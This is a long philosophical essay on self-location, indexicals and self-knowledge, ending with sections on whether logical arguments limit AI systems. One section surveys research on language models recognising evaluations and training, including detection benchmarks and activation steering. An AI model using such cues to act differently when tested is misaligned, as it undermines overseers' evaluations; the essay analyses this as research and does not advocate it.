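Suppose a level camera photographs the corner of a building. The horizontal edges of each wall are parallel in reality, but in the picture they slant towards a single vanishing point. The camera formula explains why. If a line starts at (X, Y, Z) and runs in the direction (a, b, c), the point k steps along it appears at

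(f(X + ka)/(Z + kc), f(Y + kb)/(Z + kc)).

As k grows, the starting point matters less and less, and the image approaches (fa/c, fb/c). Parallel lines have the same direction, so they approach the same point in the picture wherever they start.

The two walls have different vanishing points, one a distance u to the left of the picture's centre and the other a distance v to the right. If the walls meet at a right angle, uv = f², where f is the distance from the hole to the film. With u = 40 mm and v = 90 mm, f is 60 mm. If the near edge of a door is 2 m tall and its image is 24 mm tall, the edge was 60 × 2,000/24 = 5,000 mm, or 5 m, ahead of the camera.

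The calculation assumes that the picture is a projection through a single point, that the walls meet at a right angle and that the door is 2 m tall. None of these assumptions is in the picture. An artist with a ruler could have drawn the same lines without a camera, and without anyone standing at the place we calculated. The no-inference claim is therefore true of the picture on its own.

But the picture alone doesn't imply that there was a building either, since the artist could have made that up too. If we assume that the picture is a projection of something real, we can infer both the building and the position of the camera. So even if we can't infer a viewer from the picture alone, that doesn't make her more elusive than what she views.

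Someone might reply that a visual field contains things, not marks on paper. Moore treats it as a region of public space, in which case the building is in the field and the viewer is not. A description of the field can still depend on the viewpoint. If a friend tells us that the lamp is to the left of the tree, and we know where both are, we can infer which side she is describing them from. But we can't infer that anyone is standing there, since she may be imagining the scene. Such a description can therefore imply a position without implying that a knower occupies it.

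Wittgenstein later treated the eye as something we can learn about from experience. Voltolini quotes a passage from the *Philosophical Remarks* in which Wittgenstein imagines his eyeball fixed behind a window, so that he sees most things through it. He asks how he could tell that he was also seeing through his pupil, and answers that he could find out in essentially the same way as he could for the window. He could test the window by drawing a curtain across it, and the pupil by covering it with a card.

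### The shopper with the torn sack

The unmarked-origin claim is that a complete description of the world leaves open which knower is me. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Perry then realised that he was the shopper he was looking for and stopped to rearrange the sack.

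Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He looked in his own trolley because he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a name spoils this explanation, because "Perry came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains why he looked only if we assume that he knew he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could have pointed and truly said "He is making a mess", but he would have walked faster to catch up instead of looking in his trolley.

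"I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In another of Perry's examples, two lost campers share a guidebook but disagree about where they are. If the guidebook contains no indexicals, they could still agree about the truth of every sentence in it.

Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All the shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, and we can expect all of them to look in their own trolleys. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in the state that he would express with "I". Perry calls this a "metaphysically benign form of limited accessibility". Similarly, anyone can photograph the first camera's hole,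 but only with a camera whose hole is somewhere else.

He also considers a less benign explanation, that there are propositions only one person can express, such as the one he expressed with "I am making a mess". He has no decisive argument against such propositions, but says he believes "only in a common actual world" and sees nothing in these examples to change his mind.

### The two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so believing a proposition means believing that one's own world is in that set. He then imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and therefore know every true proposition, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

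Because the gods already know every true proposition, Lewis concludes that they lack some other kind of knowledge. A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls this kind of knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". He thinks all belief is of this kind, since even someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

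Lewis suggests that the gods may be ignorant because each has an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell which perspective is his own. If so, their ignorance comes from lacking a point of view, and having one would remove it. Lewis applies this to Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself. Reading alone doesn't tell him who he is. But he can also see the shelves around him, and a sufficiently detailed book might convince him that Rudolf Lingens is the only person in the world seeing exactly that.

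The point of view and the complete description therefore leave out different things. A god looking out from his mountain top doesn't see his own eyes, and he can't tell from a complete description of both mountains which god he is. If he had both the view and the description, he could find himself in the description and learn everything about his eyes.

### Why this is not a diagonal argument

Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, give the reason why objective information alone can't tell someone which person they are. By objective information they mean truths that hold equally for everyone in the same world. The argument has four steps:

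1. Take two people, one of whom has a certain property, such as living on the tallest mountain.
2. Give both of them all the objective truths and nothing else.
3. They now have exactly the same evidence, so if it justified one of them in concluding "I live on the tallest mountain", it would justify the other too.
4. That conclusion is true of only one of them, so the evidence does not settle the question.

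This argument depends on symmetry. It uses no altered diagonal, and neither person has to describe their own description or contradict it. It would work equally well for two dolls' houses, identical except for colour, and a letter addressed to "the doll in the red house", if the dolls could read but not see the colour of their walls.

The remedies also differ. If we add the missing row to a table, the diagonal argument produces another missing row. But a god who sees a thunderbolt leave his hand knows at once which god he is, and no similar ignorance replaces the old one. Torre and Weber describe two gods who agree about every objective truth and have each found out which god he is and which mountain is his own. Such knowers are possible, so although the unmarked-origin claim is true of descriptions without indexicals, it does not follow that knowers must be unable to locate themselves.

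### Maps and the people who use them

The philosopher Jenann Ismael uses maps to explain self-location in *The Situated Self* (2007). On her account, a creature that finds its way by an internal map has to keep relating the map to its own position, which it does through thoughts involving "I", "here" and "now".

A satnav, for example, may show the driver's car and a friend's car as identical blue dots. One dot is the driver's own because it moves when her car does and the satnav calculates its directions from there. Labelling a dot "this car" would not make it hers if the directions still started from the friend's position. A mark on a map therefore locates someone only if it has the right connections to where they are and what they do.

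Gonda and colleagues borrow Ismael's related distinction between observing the world and acting in it. Their toy subjects only observe. The model covers how a subject acquires information, but not how it chooses interactions or uses what it learns. A subject in it could have a perfect record of an object's position that never affects what the subject does.

A woman who knows that a table is immediately to her left can put a cup on it without working out how. We can describe where the table is and what she must do to reach it, but Moore thinks no description does justice to the connection she perceives between the table's place and her own ability to act. He treats her perception of this connection as a state a person can be in, not as knowledge of a truth that nobody can state. So even if he is right, the example does not support the missing-fact claim.

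### Whether "I" creates a problem of its own

Perry and Lewis convinced many philosophers that thoughts about oneself are special. Stokke separates two claims that their examples inspired. One is that nobody can act intentionally without such thoughts. The other is that these thoughts require changes to the standard theory of belief. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever reject both claims and argue that perspective has little philosophical importance.

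Their argument about belief starts from a puzzle that has nothing to do with "I", which the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, so replacing one name with the other can turn a true report of their beliefs into a false one.

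Cappelen and Dever retell the supermarket story in this form. Perry looks for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When he realises they are the same man, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His new belief explains his new behaviour, as in the original story. The review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes them as saying that the case of the two gods is "just another instance of Frege's puzzle".

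Magidor (2015), in *The Myth of the De Se*, agrees that such thoughts pose no special challenge. Torre and Weber quote her comment that Lingens could read a book containing every truth about Hesperus and still not know whether Phosphorus is a planet. Morgan (2023) illustrates this position with mammals native to Wyoming or France, which are all warm-blooded but do not form a natural group, since all mammals are warm-blooded. Likewise, thoughts involving "I" may have in common only what all thoughts have in common.

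Torre and Weber reply that objective information can solve the puzzle about Venus. If Lingens learns that the bright object visible in the evening is also the one visible in the morning, he can conclude that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But they argue from symmetry that neither god could work out which god he is from any amount of objective information.

A sceptic can answer that Lewis's definition of a proposition makes the gods' knowledge look more complete than it is. "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so Lewis counts them as one proposition. Someone who knew every proposition in his sense might still not know, in the ordinary sense, that Hesperus is Phosphorus. This is a fair criticism of Lewis, but it doesn't answer the symmetry argument, which applies however finely we divide objective truths. Torre and Weber admit that their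 contrast is less sharp than it first appears. People often identify things by their relation to themselves, as in "the man I met in the shop this morning", so many ordinary cases of Frege's puzzle may need indexical information too.

Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, accepts that many well-known examples fail to show anything special about "I", but thinks one problem remains. Philosophers have expected the content of a belief both to help explain what people do and to show when they agree. Suppose François and his wife both believe that someone is about to shoot François, and both want him to live. He ducks and she shouts a warning. If we describe them as having the same beliefs and desires, we capture their agreement but don't explain why they act differently. If we describe his belief as "someone is about to shoot me", we explain why he ducks, but she doesn't believe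 that about herself, so we no longer capture their agreement. Ninan concludes that no single content can do both jobs. This is a problem about how to describe beliefs, and it doesn't imply that the description of François leaves out a fact.

### Acting without "I"

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Cappelen and Dever suppose that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under a table. They think these beliefs and this desire can fully explain why he ducks, without the belief "I am François".

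To show how this could work, Cappelen and Dever imagine a god who brings about everything people do. A helpful god would send François under the table as soon as François had these beliefs and desires, while a less helpful god would wait until François also believed that he was François. They also imagine Stobs, an absent-minded chief executive whose assistants monitor his brain. When he wants a beer, they bring him one, so he never needs to know where he is or where the beer is. One possible counterexample is enough, because Cappelen and Dever are denying a claim about what is necessary. They don't think that people normally act like this.

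These examples make it hard to insist that every agent must have beliefs involving "I", but most of them only move the point of view elsewhere. The helpful god must move François's body and not his neighbour's, and the assistants must know which room Stobs is in. The connection between a belief and the right body remains, as in the satnav, although the believer no longer has to represent it. Another of their examples, a god whose intentions come true directly, may not need even this connection because he has no body to move.

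In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan (1990) had already argued that the relations to the world that people must allow for when they act are not, in general, the relations between an indexical and what it refers to. To pick up a cup, a woman must allow for its direction and distance, and being able to call it "that" does not give her either.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Cappelen and Dever overlook deliberation. When Margo decides to play tennis, she seems to intend that she herself will play, not just that somebody called Margo will. He also imagines a person with poor short-term memory, floating in a dark weightless chamber, who thinks "It is quiet here now" but cannot identify the place or time in any other way.

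In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains that by "essential" he meant that an indexical can convey something to other people that another term for the same thing would not. If Jane tells her office-mate at a minute to noon, "My meeting starts at noon," he can expect her to leave at some time that day. If she says, "My meeting starts now," he understands why she is running down the corridor. Perry says many critics have misunderstood him, and that he never claimed an agent needs an inner word for "I" or "now". When a waiter puts a beer in front of Perry, seeing it leads him to reach for it, without an inner word to tell him whose it is.

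On this account, Perry and his critics hold similar views. Both can accept that creatures may act successfully without thinking about themselves as "I", and neither treats the thought "I am making a mess" as knowledge of a hidden object.

### Whether first-person facts are an addition to the world

Other philosophers think that a description of the world without indexicals leaves out something real. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considers a description of the world that treats no person as its centre and includes everything about everyone, including Thomas Nagel. He asks how any one of these people could be *him*, and doubts that explaining how the word "I" works can answer this. He answers that each of us has an objective self, which forms a conception of the world from no particular position. When he thinks "I am Thomas Nagel", his objective self recognises the person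 through whom it views the world.

If the objective self is only an ability Nagel has, like a photographer's ability to use other people's pictures, then a complete description of Nagel would already include it, and it would add nothing. If it is something more, we could add it to the centreless description, but then everyone would have one. Nagel could still ask which of them was his, so the original question would remain open.

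Caspar Hare goes further in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). He defends a view on which one person's experiences are present in a way that nobody else's are. He thinks this would help explain why a person may reasonably care more about their own pain than about a stranger's. But the stranger can make the same claim. If she is wrong, the world contains one privileged subject, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that I am that subject. If her claim is true from her point of view and mine is true from mine, the view becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary fact that each of us has our own experiences.

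Kit Fine described the general conflict in *Tense and Reality* (2005). He was mainly concerned with time, and with whether reality includes facts such as "It is raining now", but he extended the discussion to the first person. Reality cannot at once include first-person facts, favour no subject, be the same for everyone and be coherent. One option he explored was to give up coherence, so that reality consists of fragments that do not fit together into a single whole.

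List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, presents a similar conflict between four claims:

- **First-person realism:** there are first-person facts.
- **Non-solipsism:** I am not the only subject with such facts.
- **Non-fragmentation:** the facts of a world fit together coherently.
- **One world:** all subjects belong to the same world.

He argues that any three of these claims are consistent but that all four together are not. Suppose Ana has a toothache and Ben does not. If the first two claims are true, it is a fact from Ana's side that I am in pain, and a fact from Ben's side that I am not. If both facts belong to one world, that world contains a contradiction, which the third claim rules out.

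List's own theory gives up the claim that there is one world. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (2022) he proposes that each subject has its own world, centred on that subject, and that these worlds share all their third-person facts. When Ana is in pain at the dentist, her world contains the first-person fact she would express as "I am in pain", and Ben's does not, but both worlds contain the fact that the dentist is treating Ana.

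The simplest response is to reject first-person realism. "Ana is in pain" and "Ben is not in pain" don't contradict each other, and someone who knows both knows why Ana says "I am in pain" and Ben says "I am not". Similarly, a church may be to the left of a tower when seen from the north and to its right when seen from the south, and explaining this doesn't require two worlds.

List argues against this response in *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (2023) on the grounds that first-person facts do not supervene on third-person ones, meaning that the first-person facts could differ even if all the third-person facts were the same. The two gods seem to illustrate this, since all the third-person facts are the same for both, but only one can truly say "I live on the tallest mountain". List infers that if physical facts are third-person facts, some facts are not physical.

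However, the same reasoning applies to "here". Suppose it is raining in Leeds and dry in Hull. These facts are the same for people in both cities, yet "It is raining here" is true only in Leeds. Few people would conclude that each city has its own world, or that the weather involves non-physical facts. Whether the sentence is true varies from place to place, and the rain in Leeds explains this completely.

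Someone who believes in first-person facts can reply that Leeds doesn't experience its rain, whereas Ana does feel her toothache. This is a better reason to believe in them, but it depends on consciousness, not on having a point of view. A camera has a point of view too, and we can state everything about its position without adding facts that exist only for the camera. So an argument that first-person facts are an addition to the world has to show that experience itself cannot be described in the third person. The pinhole, the sugar trail and the two gods don't show this, because we can tell all three stories without mentioning what anything feels like.

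Even if first-person facts existed, they would not make the subject elusive to herself. Ana knows about her own toothache better than anyone. Torre, in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, discusses Patrick Grim's argument that no being can be omniscient, because none could know what a person knows in knowing something about himself as himself. Torre replies that, on Lewis's theory, there are two senses in which someone else can know the same thing, and that one of them leaves room for an omniscient being. If Grim is right, Ana has knowledge about herself that nobody else can have.

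## Whether any of the arguments binds every AI architecture

An argument limits every AI system only if its premises are true of every architecture and its conclusion rules out something a designer might want. For example, no calendar can show a 32nd of May, but publishers have no reason to want one that does. They might want to correct a calendar after it has been printed, which is impossible on paper, but a phone calendar can be updated.

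Designers might want a system to describe its own program, report its present state, predict its actions or recognise a test. The table lists five arguments and five kinds of system, and each cell gives what the argument rules out for that kind of system. A fixed network on a single pass turns one input into one output and keeps nothing afterwards. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same.

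| Argument | Fixed network, single pass | Agent with memory | Agent that can read its own weights and logs | Several models examining one another | System that outputs probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor-style table | One pattern of outputs, which need not be true of the network | One pattern of memory contents, which need not be true of the agent | One self-description, which need not be a true one | One list of verdicts that no model gives | Nothing, if the alteration must be continuous |
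| Halting and Rice | Nothing, since every pass ends | Nothing in principle if its memory is fixed; if its memory can grow, a general method for deciding what such agents will do | A method that is right about every program, but not a proof about its own | A method that is right about every program, even if the models pool their work | An exact method for deciding, for every program, whether a probability exceeds a given number |
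| Containment | Telling apart situations that give it the same input | A complete record of its present state, including the record | A complete and current log, but not a copy of its weights | A complete record, inside the group, of the group's present state | Certainty about its whole present state, but not a reasonable probability |
| Self-prediction | A definite forecast, if its wiring reverses every forecast | A definite forecast that it remembers and then defies | In general, a full simulation of itself that finishes before it acts | Each model predicting everything about the others | A definite forecast of each random choice, but not a correct probability |
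| Point of view | Which copy it is, if every copy gets the same input | Which copy it is, until the copies' memories differ | Which copy it is from the weights alone, but not from a log that names the machine | Which model it is, until another model tells it | Certainty about which copy it is, but not a probability |

The Cantor-style argument applies to almost all of these systems, but an accurate self-model does not need the pattern that the argument excludes. The argument fails for probabilities if it must alter them continuously, because any continuous alteration leaves at least one probability unchanged.

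Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a method that designers do want, one that could check every program. But the theorems concern programs that can use unlimited memory. An agent with a fixed amount of memory, fixed rules and no new input must eventually stop or repeat itself, like Sifnaios's feedback systems, so anyone could learn what it does by waiting. The wait may be impractically long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so for real machines the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

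The containment argument comes closest to passing both parts of the test. During a single pass without random noise, everything inside a network depends only on its input and weights. If a tester sends a prompt identical to a real customer's, every number inside the network is the same in both cases, so nothing in it can show which prompt it received. Adding memory doesn't help, because a thorough tester could reproduce the memory too. The same limit applies to any system that can stay the same while its surroundings change, and a designer might well want to overcome it. But the system is missing a fact about its surroundings, namely where its input came from.

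The problem of containment also arises for an agent that must log every operation it performs. Writing an entry is itself an operation that needs an entry, so the log is never complete. The designer can instead have the agent log only its other operations and add a note that every entry takes the same three steps to write. The log then covers everything the agent did, except for faults in the logging itself.

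Several models can check one another's work, but they can't all predict one another completely. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no physical computer can predict itself in every respect. One question it would have to answer is whether its own answer will be "no", and neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. The paper also proves that computers whose inputs can vary independently can't form a circle in which each completely predicts the next. For example, if model A can predict everything about model B's answers, and B everything about model C's, then C can't predict everything about A's. The models can still check one another usefully, because a reviewer looking for a particular fault doesn't need to foresee every answer.

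The point-of-view argument applies to AI in practice because an operator can run many copies of one model. If two copies receive the same input, neither can tell whether it is running in Dublin or Oslo, just as neither of Lewis's gods could tell which mountain was his. Naming the city in each copy's prompt settles the question.

Any system that doesn't know some truth also has a blindspot like Nora's about the rain in Lima, whatever its architecture. But a designer could remove a blindspot about the weather by giving the system a weather report.

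### Interpretability and the missing row

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, usually from outside. Nova Spivack concludes that this research has a "structural ceiling". His theorem applies the Cantor-style argument to self-models, and he takes it to cover any AI system that models itself or receives a model of itself from someone else. He thinks better tools only move the gap.

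We can test this on a network small enough to understand completely. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a hidden unit that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is the sum of the inputs minus twice the hidden unit:

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ, and the table shows everything it does. Suppose it also stored the list of its four outputs, 0, 1, 1, 0, and had the same list available in all four cases. By the theorem, it would then lack the list 1, 0, 0, 1, which gives the wrong output in every case. A researcher who wants to understand the network has no reason to want that list.

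Large networks are much harder to interpret, but for other reasons. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can list its response to each one. Researchers must look for shorter descriptions, and they may not find good ones.

Spivack concedes that researchers can make systems far more interpretable and can certify their understanding of particular parts. He recommends working part by part instead of aiming for completeness. The advice may be good, but the size of the networks is a better reason for it than the theorem.

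### Whether a network can tell training from use

Fields and colleagues conclude from their Theorem 1 that no artificial neural network can represent to itself whether it is in training. They consider supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights using a supervisor's corrections. A switch with a single control bit alternates the network between training mode, in which these adjustments happen, and processing mode, in which it responds to its task with fixed weights. Fields and colleagues point out that only the switch has access to the bit.

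They then imagine that a designer sends this information to the network too, and argue that this would have no effect because its value would be constant throughout training and constant throughout processing. But a value can be constant within each mode and still differ between them. Passers-by can tell whether a shop is open from a sign that reads "Open" all day and "Closed" all night.

The argument is more convincing as a point about learning. If the bit is 0 throughout training, the network gets no practice responding to a 1. But the designer can connect the bit directly to an output, so that the network prints "in training" for 0 and "in use" for 1. A language model could also learn what the bit means from a sentence in its training text.

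Fields and colleagues are partly right about networks without such a signal. These networks can detect a difference between training and use only if their inputs, weights or internal activity differ, because otherwise they respond identically in both.

Training can produce such differences. On awareness of training, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a paper by Fornasiere and colleagues, which reports that language models detect dropout and random noise in their activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random, and engineers normally use it only during training, so a network that detects it has evidence that it is being trained.

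Most of the published evidence is about whether models can recognise a test. This is different from recognising training, because a test normally doesn't change the weights. But being tested and being trained are both facts about a model's situation, and a bit that marked tests would also be constant throughout each test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Of these, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. The models were scored by AUROC, which is roughly how often a model rates an evaluation transcript as more test-like than an ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

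Part of this ability is a response to style. In a separate comparison of six models, all six rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings.

Heidari and colleagues gave six models 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as a real user's request or as part of an evaluation. From these they calculated a direction in each model's activations that runs from evaluation to ordinary use. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of the difference between the two. But when the researchers shifted the activations towards the evaluation end, several models referred to testing more often.

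Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic, style and length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the ability to distinguish the two contexts grows with size. According to research summarised in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), models can also describe some of their own habits, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without being explicitly trained to.

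Fields and colleagues could reply that all this is guesswork from cues, since Theorem 1 allows heuristic self-models. But their conclusion would then be only that a network can't be certain whether it is in training. It could still represent that it is in training, just as a weather forecaster can represent tomorrow's rain without being certain that it will fall.

### Finite systems and their own limits

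The most ambitious form of the argument from logic to AI concerns awareness. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that no consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" can produce by itself the theorem that it has blind spots. He infers that no amount of training will make an AI system aware of its own limits unless something changes what the system can observe.

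A finite syntactic system, as Buono defines it, has finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for replacing one expression with another. In one of his examples, s(x) stands for the number after x, and two rules are enough for addition:

- 0 + x → x
- s(x) + y → s(x + y)

These rules turn s(0) + s(0) into s(0 + s(0)) and then into s(s(0)), so 1 + 1 = 2. Buono then introduces new symbols a and b. Neither rule applies to a + b, because a is not 0 and does not have the form s(x). He calls such expressions frozen. The system supposedly cannot derive the truth that frozen expressions exist.

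This claim depends on one premise, which Buono states as "the rules act on terms, not on themselves". To discover that some expression is frozen, a system would have to list its rules, note the outermost symbol in what each rule replaces, and find a symbol that is not among those it noted. He thinks that rules for rewriting expressions cannot do this.

The premise is true of the two rules for addition, which cannot describe anything, but not of finite systems in general, because rules are text and a system can take text as data. A short program could read the two rules, find that both replace expressions whose outermost symbol is +, and compare this with the full list of symbols, 0, s and +. It could then report that 0 is a frozen expression because no rule replaces it on its own. A larger set of rewriting rules can carry out any computation, and by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can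 obtain its own text, so such a system can check its own rules in this way.

In the proof of his most general theorem, Buono also argues that a system that proved facts about itself would need to represent itself, which would create an infinite hierarchy of levels that no finite system could contain. This is the regress of Royce's maps, which the three-line program that prints itself avoids.

The regress also conflicts with Buono's main theorem, which covers only systems that can encode their own elements. The proof needs this condition to construct a self-referential sentence. The theorem would apply to nothing if no finite system could represent itself, and the regress doesn't occur in any system that can.

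Gödel's theorem supports a weaker claim. A consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can't prove its own Gödel sentence, and adding that sentence as an axiom gives a new theory with a new Gödel sentence. But such a theory can prove that, if it is consistent, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence, so it can establish its own limit as well as any mathematician who hasn't settled whether the theory is consistent.

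Buono applies his theorem to a language model by giving each possible context its own rule, which adds the model's most probable next token. On this definition, a model derives whatever it writes. Suppose a toy model always responds to its only prompt with "There are sentences that I never write." The sentence is true because the model never writes anything else, so this finite system has derived a truth about its own limits.

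Buono could reply that the toy's designer supplied the sentence. He accepts that a system can understand the theorem about its limits once someone communicates it, and denies only that the system can originate it without such information in its input. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of Gödel. If that counts as communication, nothing such a model wrote about its limits could be original, however well it reasoned, and the claim about training would be true by definition. By the same standard, a logician who learned Gödel's theorem from a textbook could never work out a limit of her own reasoning for herself.

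Buono also concedes that practical language models probably aren't expressive enough for his main theorem to apply to them, so he applies it to a model joined to a proof checker. The theorem then gives a statement that this combined system can't prove, though a different system might.

### The cost of simulating oneself

An agent that has its own program could try to predict its own behavior by simulating itself. According to *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, a machine with a limit of T steps can't decide whether it stops within T steps. Simulating T steps of an arbitrary machine takes at least T steps, and reporting the result takes at least one more, so the machine can't answer before step T + 1.

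The proof concerns an arbitrary machine, but the paper applies it to a machine that examines itself. This doesn't follow, because a particular machine may have an easier way to reach the answer. A program can print "I stop within ten steps" and then stop, which makes its output true without any simulation. If a program counts to a million and then rings a bell, we can read its instructions and know that it will ring the bell without doing the counting.

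The time limit does apply to general methods. Suppose a checker could determine, in slightly fewer than T steps, whether any given program stops within T steps. As in the halting problem, a program could then run the checker on itself and use the remaining steps to do the opposite of the checker's answer, making that answer wrong.

*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* contains a different argument. A universal computer, which can run any program, can't always predict its own results before it produces them. If it is already using the fastest way to produce a result, predicting that result sooner would be an even faster way to produce it, which is impossible.

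*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) turns Wolpert's abstract limit on self-prediction into a laboratory procedure. A predictor, which can be part of the system it analyses, must predict the recorded outcome of a single run by a fixed deadline. The paper attributes the limit to self-reference, not quantum randomness, because the recorded outcome is deterministic. A predictor outside the system, or one that could report after the deadline, would not face this limit.

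In general, then, a system can't keep a complete simulation of itself running in real time. It can still have a complete simulation with a delay, like the computer that at 12:10 has a description of its state at 12:01. It can also have a partial model that keeps up. Suppose an agent works for 59 minutes of every hour and spends the last minute summarising its log. At ten o'clock it has an account of its work since nine, except for the summarising, which it can include in the next one. Its user probably wants to know which files it changed and why, and probably doesn't need the value of every number in its memory.

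### Where the system ends

These verdicts all depend on what we count as part of the system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes this point about self-modification. During training, an algorithm outside the network usually changes the weights, so the network doesn't modify itself. If we count the algorithm as part of the system, the system does modify itself. The same choice affects what a system can represent or predict:

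| Question | Network alone | Network with its training algorithm and mode switch | Whole pipeline, including logs and other computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change its own weights in training? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does its state show whether training is in progress? | Only if its inputs, weights or activity differ | Yes, through the switch | Yes |
| Can it simulate the network faster than the network runs? | Not in general | Not without spare computing power | Yes, on a faster computer |
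| Can it keep a complete record of its own present state? | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

Drawing a wider boundary can remove a limit on the smaller system, but the larger system has a limit of its own. The pipeline can use its faster computer to simulate the network ahead of time, but in general it can't simulate all of itself ahead of time, because it includes that computer.

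Koch warns that widening the boundary changes what we are discussing and gives the original part no new ability. The mode switch records whether training is in progress, but that doesn't mean the network has this information. A limit on the network also doesn't imply a limit on the pipeline. Fields and colleagues' argument about training concerns the network and the switch separately, so it leaves open what the two can represent together.

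Koch also distinguishes what a system can represent about itself from what an engineer can inspect. An engineer may be able to read every weight of a network that has no access to its own weights. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues could tell from a model's activations whether a prompt resembled a test, but this alone doesn't show that the model used the information. Their experiments that altered the activations are better evidence that it did, because the changes affected what the models wrote.

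A model can also receive information about itself from outside. Suppose an engineer examines a model's activations and adds a line to its next prompt: "Your activations resemble those of a model in a test." The model may have had no way to discover this alone, but it can now use it like any other fact in its prompt. Such help counts against the missing-fact claim.
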